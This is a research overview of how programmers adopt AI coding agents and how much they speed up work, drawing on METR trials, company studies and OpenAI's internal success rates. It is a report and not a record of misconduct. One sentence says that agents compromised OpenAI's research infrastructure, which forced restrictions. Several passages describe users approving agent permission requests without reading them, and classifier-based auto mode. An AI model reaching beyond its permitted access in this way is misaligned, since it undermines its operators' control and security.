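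The two companies' figures are more than a year apart and measure different things. Google counted AI suggestions that engineers accepted, which can include single-line completions. Anthropic counts merged code that it attributes to Claude, most of which presumably comes from agents. Neither figure measures how closely people directed or corrected the AI. Both companies also sell coding tools and give their staff easy access to them, so their figures are a poor guide to other firms.

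### How much freedom users give agents

Depth of use also depends on how closely people supervise the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the length of Claude Code's turns, each of which ends when Claude Code finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the longest one in a thousand turns went from lasting more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

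This increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were gradually learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and that existing models could already handle more independence than users allowed them. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic suggests was partly because the number of users doubled within weeks, bringing in many beginners.

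As Anthropic points out, these 45 minutes aren't comparable with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, because METR's horizons are in human working time and these turns are in the agent's running time. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that deployment was far behind. Faster models also make turns shorter, even if users trust them more.

Approval settings are a more direct measure of trust. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Some of this difference may be because people who dislike giving up control stop using the tool sooner.

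Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to intervening occasionally. Anthropic found a similar pattern in agents that other companies build on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex ones.

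Permission requests may have provided less supervision than expected from their number. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic believes many people were approving requests without reading them, although a high approval rate is to be expected because most individual actions are harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

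On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers who had not chosen another setting. In this mode, software checks each of the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Later figures for automatic approval will be harder to interpret, because many users will give the agent more freedom without having decided to.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took around ten actions per instruction on average. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the shares spent running software, analysing data and writing documents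 rose. Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person present, which are a substantial part of all use, so the results understate how much people delegate.

### What developers report

Surveys can reach programmers whose work never appears on GitHub. *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, found that 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day. Agent use was much lower, with about 31% of developers using one at least once a month (Tech Brew, 2025).

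Stack Overflow (2026) ran a shorter survey in April 2026 and found that agent use had almost doubled, to 59%. Daily use at work rose even faster, from 14% to 37%. Daily use was 40% among developers and 52% among software architects, who design systems and may write less code themselves. It was 28% among academic researchers.

Another 2026 survey, the State of AI, asked 7,258 web developers how much of their code AI generated. The average answer was 56%, up from 28% a year earlier, according to the blog post *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026). Few developers can measure this, so the answers are largely impressions. The figure also covers all AI tools, not just coding agents.

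None of these surveys gives the true share for all programmers. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow's annual respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors are more likely to see the survey. The questions also changed, from AI tools in the "development process" in 2025 to tools or agents "in your role at work" in 2026. The April survey may also have reached a different group from the annual one. These problems make the exact size of the increase uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a rise in daily agent use from 14% to 37%.

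The share of respondents who use agents (59%) and the share of established projects with traces of agent use (26% to 33%) can both be right, because a count of people differs from a count of projects, many of which have only a few contributors. Robbes and colleagues also expect use to be higher in companies than in public projects, because employers pay for subscriptions that volunteers would have to buy themselves.

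### Uptake and usefulness

The project data and the surveys leave little doubt that programmers took up agents very quickly. Agents spread to established projects within about a year of the first widely used products, and many people who tried them began using them daily. Reluctance to try agents did little to slow adoption, at least among programmers.

This is weak evidence that agents were useful. The project count can hardly fall, because a project with one AI-assisted commit since January 2025 stays in it even if its owners have since stopped using agents. People may also adopt a tool because their employer wants them to or because they expect it to improve. Use can also rise while trust falls. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Stack Overflow survey respondents using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to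 46%.

How often projects keep the code is somewhat better evidence. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers later reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For another agent, OpenHands, the rate was 1.4%, compared with 1.0% for people. These low rates suggest that most merged AI work was at least tolerable. But they exclude work that developers rejected before merging, and people may give agents easier tasks.

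Anthropic's session data also include failures. According to its classifier, users in software jobs achieved at least part of their aim in 89% of the sessions that produced code. Only 34% counted as "verified" successes, which required full success and firm evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. The true success rate could be anywhere between the two, since many successful sessions leave no such evidence. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code. To learn whether agents saved time, researchers have to compare similar work done with and without them.

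## Did coding agents lead to faster work and more finished software?

In the first half of 2025, METR compared experienced programmers working with and without AI and found that they were slower with it. Evidence from later tools suggests that they speed up work, although the size of the speed-up is still uncertain. Much less of the gain reaches finished software, because people still have to review what agents write, release it and choose to use it.

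### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers from large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Without random assignment, developers would use AI on the tasks that suit it best, and a difference in time might come from the tasks rather than from AI. Because the list was set in advance, nobody could look more productive by splitting one task into several.

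The developers finished 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured the percentage change in time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

Tasks took 34% longer on average with AI, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

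The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers were otherwise fairly good at judging how long their work would take, since the tasks they expected to take longer generally did.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

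Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Inexperience with Cursor may not explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, who showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with it. With only 16 developers, these comparisons are weak evidence either way.

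The trial covered an unusually difficult setting for AI. Becker and colleagues thought that small new projects, or work on unfamiliar code, might still go much faster. But the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from the same kind of project, and those scores did not indicate that the projects' own developers would lose time.

### Why the follow-up could not measure the speed-up

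METR began a second trial in August 2025, using the same coin-flip design and newer tools. METR (2026) published the results in February. By then the trial had covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
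| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning developers, the estimate changed from a clear slowdown to a substantial time saving. But only ten of the original 16 came back, and both intervals in the second trial include zero. METR's larger concern was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

To see why this biases the result, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts each of the other four to half an hour. With AI, the ten tasks take 14 hours instead of 20, a saving of 30%.

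In the trial, each task the developer submits has a 50% chance of being off-limits to AI. To avoid that risk, the developer holds back two of the four tasks on which AI helps most. The remaining eight would take 16 hours without AI and 13 with it, so the trial measures a saving of about 19%. If the developer holds back all four, the trial measures no saving. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

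Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

The same bias affected who took part. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial missed some of the people who expected the most from AI. The lower pay probably made it easier to refuse. Some participants did not finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on the slowest tasks, work without AI would look quicker than it really was.

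Measuring time had also become harder. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the true time savings are probably larger than the measured ones. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. In the example, a true saving of 30% could be measured as 19% or as zero, depending on how many tasks the developer held back, and METR cannot observe those tasks.

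In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) made a rough correction for tasks and developers missing from the second trial. TFD estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole trial, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that they resembled the high end of those in the trial, TFD arrived at an overall saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favoured AI, but the estimate could still be too low if the missing tasks were unlike any that developers submitted. For example, they could have included jobs that AI shortens from 20 hours to two, a saving of 90%.

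### Speed and value

Researchers can ask people who are unwilling to work without AI how much it helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

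Both answers can be correct, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken a long time to build by hand, but it matters little to the project.

Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on important work. With AI, the same work takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other ten on dashboards and small tools that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, all of this would take 120 hours, so the researcher is three times as fast. But the researcher wouldn't have spent 80 hours on those tools. If they are worth as much as 20 hours of important work done without AI, the week's output is worth 60 of those hours instead of 40, or 1.5 times as much.

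A speed estimate counts every task as if it were worth the time it would have taken by hand. The more people use AI for tasks that were previously not worth doing, the more the estimate overstates the value gained. METR (2026) analysed records of Claude Code use by seven of its technical staff and found similarly large time savings, by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they gave to Claude Code in January 2026. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true gain in productivity was substantially lower.

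Even the survey's value estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR examined seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

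Looking back to March 2025, respondents gave a median estimate that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial was running that month, and AI was slowing its developers down while they believed it was saving them time. The two groups did different work, so the trial doesn't prove the survey wrong, but a remembered gain of 30% is small enough that it could be entirely an illusion. On the same question, the median for March 2026 was 2 times as valuable. An error of the size found in the trial would not explain all of that gain.

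### From passing tests to merged code

Writing code faster helps an open-source project only if its maintainers agree to merge the changes. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests written by AI models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

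The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions to the same kinds of problems. They accepted only 68% of them, even though all 47 were already part of the projects. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's work, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' judgments than when based on automated grading. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or did not follow the project's standards. Others broke different parts of the code or did not fix the original problem.

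Most models in the study improved on their predecessors, but test scores did not always measure the improvement. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the additional solutions had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains came mainly from better code quality.

Scores from maintainers also rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. That would mean the gap was widening, but METR considers the evidence weak. The difference was much smaller and statistically insignificant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

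The comparison may be too harsh on agents because each model had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the code quality problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write. The results do not cover models released after September 2025.

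### A company that doubled its pull requests

One of the larger measured workplace gains comes from a company that pushed strongly for AI use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers 12 months to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, mainly Cursor and later Claude Code.

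The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

This increase includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main model is

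$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1 A_{it} + \beta_2 \log(1 + C_{i,t-1})$$

where *y* is the number of pull requests that developer *i* opened in month *t*. The term *α* covers lasting differences between developers, and *δ* covers whatever affected everyone in that month. *A* is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise. *C* is the number of lines AI had written for the developer by the end of the previous month.

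The estimate for *β*₁ was 0.11, which means that output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it rose further with accumulated use. At the level of use in April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, which multiplies output by *e*^0.38, or 1.46. He and colleagues therefore use 1.46, rather than 2.09, as their main estimate.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the company did not assign AI use at random, and productive developers may use AI more. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% result could be due to chance. He and colleagues argue that these methods miss much of an effect that grows with use.

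A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the count. The easiest way would be to split work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The increase also began when each developer started using AI, and the count changed little when the company announced the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Breaking the results down by the age of the code makes them easier to reconcile with METR's first trial. In repositories created since 2022, AI use raised output by 44%. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12% and could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only reason. Few companies combine unlimited AI budgets with so much new code, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit for the industry.

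### Why the bottleneck moves

The company's reviewers had trouble keeping up. A simple calculation shows why this happens when one stage of a process speeds up. Suppose a team can write 10 changes a week, review 12 and release 15. A change is finished only after all three stages, so the slowest stage sets the weekly output:

$$\text{output} = \min(\text{written}, \text{reviewed}, \text{released})$$

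| Changes per week | Can write | Can review | Can release | Finished | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | 12 | 15 | 10 | Writing |
| Writing three times as fast | 30 | 12 | 15 | 12 | Review |
| Review also three times as fast | 30 | 36 | 15 | 15 | Release |

Tripling the speed of writing code raises output by only 20%, and 18 unreviewed changes pile up every week. Writing code even faster doesn't raise output any further. If the team also triples its review speed, the total gain reaches 50%, and beyond that it can finish more only by releasing faster.

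At the company He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. If reviewers were already working at full capacity in early 2025 and kept the same pace and standards, they could have handled only about half of the new total.

It handled the rest mainly by changing what counted as review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives approximate totals:

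| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with a written comment grew to about 1.7 times their earlier number, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Each person therefore did about as much careful review as before, and most of the additional work received either an approval without comment or no human review.

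This did not necessarily make the software worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers did not start fixing bugs unusually often after merging AI-written code. But these checks cover only problems that someone notices and fixes soon, so they miss code that works now but becomes hard to maintain later. After the first human review, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developers.

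### Releases and users

Most developers do not work at companies with pull request targets. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's private data on who used its Copilot tools. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, "sync" agents that work alongside the developer, and "async" agents that complete a task on their own.

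The researchers matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who never did. They used the non-adopter's activity from exactly one year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have used it without leaving a trace. They compared how each pair's activity changed around the date of adoption. As a check, they repeated the analysis for two tools that do not use AI and found very small effects. This makes it less likely that people adopt new tools just when they are about to become busier.

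Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding sync agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding async agents brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller for finished software:

| Output per developer | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
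| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as many lines of code but released packaged, installable versions of their software only 30% more often.

These figures average each developer's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. The effects were larger among less active developers, so total commits rose by less than 180%. The rows also cover different people. Most of the sample had no releases before adoption and was left out of the releases figure, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. This may explain part of the drop from 180% to 30%, though the gains also shrink at every stage in between.

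Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a milder version of the bottleneck calculation. In their model, an abundance of code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage, but only to a limited extent. If output at one stage rises by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stays the same, output at the next stage rises by the factor

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

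Here *θ* is how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As *σ* approaches zero, output approaches the level set by the slowest stage. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3.

If *θ* is one half, tripling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by about 24%, close to the 26% that an unlimited amount of code would produce. Larger gains require either more human effort at the later stage or tools that take over some of the work there. The formula holds human effort fixed at each stage, but developers who save time writing code could spend it on review, so the real limit may be higher.

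A release also has no effect until someone uses it. Demirer and colleagues tracked new software in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading open-source programs. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or number of ratings, did not increase in any of the four. The share of new apps without even a modest audience rose.

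Many of the additional apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer than three months to find users because people have limited time to try new software. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which agents could improve without any effect on download counts.

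## How well do agents do on real work inside AI companies?

AI companies have records, which outside researchers lack, of what task a worker gave an agent, what the agent did and whether the worker had to step in. OpenAI's records suggest that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. Reliability seems to have improved much less. A rough calculation from the same records suggests that the agents could finish 80% of tasks only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes.

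AI companies are favourable workplaces for agents because their staff build the models, often use new versions before anyone else, and have an employer who pays for heavy use.

### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI has described its researchers' use of agents in two reports, both with the main title *Research acceleration* (2026). The first, published on 6 September, gives success rates for January to July, and an update published on 18 November extends the figures to October. In the September report, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

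For the September report, OpenAI took a random 2% of ordinary conversations between staff and agents, according to a comment in *Research acceleration*, a discussion of the report on LessWrong. It then used an AI agent, called an "agentic classifier", to judge whether the tasks had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on its charts with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

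The tasks are real, but both measurements are less reliable than the timings and automatic scoring in METR's benchmark. OpenAI estimates how long the tasks would take a person, and a classifier can mistake plausible work for finished work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work at OpenAI that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

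Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also change the result considerably. If 35 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 25 are uncertain, the success rate among the clear cases is 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 60%.

The successes in the September report include tasks on which people helped. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November report gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. According to Naam, OpenAI also updated its methodology for that report, so the two reports' figures don't form a single series.

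### From March to October

The November report compares two groups of tasks:

| Estimated human time | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at these success rates more than doubled in seven months. This conclusion doesn't depend on a fitted curve, but it assumes that the tasks in each group stayed about equally hard.

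Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its agents' apparent improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Such changes could bias the figures in either direction. Researchers who trust an agent more may give it vaguer or harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement. They may also learn which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same.

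The September report contains a hint of the second effect. In January, researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they used agents more for every kind of work, especially for technical help and monitoring training runs, both of which agents do unusually well.

The overall success rate can rise even if agents don't improve, because easy tasks may become a larger share of their work. Suppose agents succeed at 75% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If easy tasks grow from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate rises from 34.5% to 48%. OpenAI's separate figures for each task length reduce this problem, but tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty.

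On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training software, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Some tasks, such as launching a training run, may have become harder for agents after that.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even in October, agents working alone finished only about a third of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the success rates are compatible with OpenAI's claim only because its definition includes human direction.

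### Some kinds of work go much better than others

OpenAI's agents are good at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce or improve a model, but poor at writing the inference and serving software that runs the finished model for users. The table combines figures from the November report, TechRadar, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

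| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 54 percentage points, more than twice the gain from March to October. Task length may explain part of the difference, since checking a training run probably takes less time than building new serving software.

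The low figure for inference code is surprising because agents score best on coding benchmarks. Inference code has to run fast on particular hardware and fit into a large existing system, so passing a set of tests is probably only a small part of what OpenAI's engineers want from it. Similarly, the maintainers in METR's review rejected half of the changes that had passed tests.

Some evidence that does not depend on the classifier also supports the high figure for technical questions. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel with human helpers. Agents therefore seem to have taken over work that colleagues used to do.

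Agents did much less of the thinking about what to research. In the September report, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of their output. For the November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the core ideas behind its recent models came from. Infobae reports that researchers in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model released in September.

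Their answers for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, were more mixed. Some of the pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

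Several researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone tries it at a larger scale. One believed people still had better ideas than agents but was not confident that this would last. These are a few people's impressions, but they fit METR's tests, in which models also did worst where no program could check the answer.

### A rough time horizon for real work

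The two groups of tasks are just enough to estimate a time horizon for OpenAI's agents. What follows is rough arithmetic and not something OpenAI has published. It uses the same curve as METR's benchmark, which can also be written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

As before, *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. A reasonable typical length for each group is the geometric mean of its limits, which is about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and twice that, about 5.7 hours, for the longer ones.

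In March the odds of success were 0.23/0.77, or 0.30, on the shorter tasks and 0.15 on the longer ones. Doubling the length halved the odds, so the slope was 1. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54. Doubling the length now divided the odds by only 1.58, which gives a slope of 0.66. Solving for the lengths at 50% and 80% success gives the following:

| | March | October | Growth | Implied doubling time |
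|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.0 | 0.66 | – | – |
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's benchmark horizons, while the 80% horizon hardly moved because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. The agents' success rate on longer tasks came closer to their rate on shorter ones, and extending a flatter curve to very short tasks predicts more failures there.

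The October 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is fairly reliable because it lies within the range OpenAI measured. The 80% horizon is an extrapolation to tasks about seven times shorter than any in the two groups, and small errors change it a great deal. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. At 37%, it would be less than 10 minutes. Either change would leave the 50% horizon between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. The data are therefore consistent with the 80% horizon having barely grown or nearly doubled.

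Naam's estimate is a partial check on the calculation above. He puts the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents at 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. His figure would be lower without the adjustment, so the exact match is a coincidence, but both results put the horizon at minutes rather than hours.

The adjustment also points to a problem with the fitted curve. If a request makes no sense or a tool is broken, the agent fails however short the task is. As with METR's benchmark, such failures flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. Mixing different kinds of work has a similar effect. Suppose half the tasks are monitoring jobs, which agents almost always finish, and half are inference code, which they almost never finish, whatever the length. Success would hardly depend on length, and the 80% horizon would be tiny or nonexistent,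 even though the agents were dependable on half the work.

Google published a comparable chart with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September. Naam reads the chart as showing an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for tasks inside the company. The chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show a trend.

Google's chart makes it less likely that the short horizon is an artifact of OpenAI's classifier. If success at Google falls with task length as it did at OpenAI in March or October, a nine-minute horizon at 80% success would correspond to between 36 and 73 minutes at 50%. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because nine and 16 minutes are less than one doubling apart, Naam adjusted OpenAI's number upwards, and the two workforces may delegate quite different tasks.

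### Use and spending grew faster than success

OpenAI's researchers gave their agents far more to do during the same months. The figures below value each researcher's daily use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers:

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

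The median rose about fourfold in two months. At October's rate, it would total roughly $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI presumably pays less than its list prices to run the agents.

Before June, all the agents together ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked. By October, each researcher's agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At busy moments, two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and iXBT reports that more than a tenth had at least 16.

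These numbers don't measure useful work, because an agent adds to spending and running time even when it fails. OpenAI expects research to speed up by less than these figures suggest. Its staff ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since records began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown. Work that agents can't do also takes up a larger share of researchers' time as other work gets faster.

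OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the first answer implies that six people with agents do as much as ten without, so each is about 1.7 times as productive. The true figure would be lower if the last few people on a team add less than the first. This estimate is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that technical workers gave METR for the value of their work, but both rely on people imagining how they would manage without AI, which is a weakness.

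In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. The poll was very small, and the respondents work for the company that makes the model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Faster research should eventually lead to better models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to try to find out whether this was happening. According to thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, spending on agents, surveys and counts of code. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

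METR wrote a roughly 100-page report, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it model access and free usage.

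The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. According to Infobae, the document accompanying Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, which did not yet include the newest unreleased models.

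The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of those models, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders can't test these models, so they can't reproduce the 1.9 figure.

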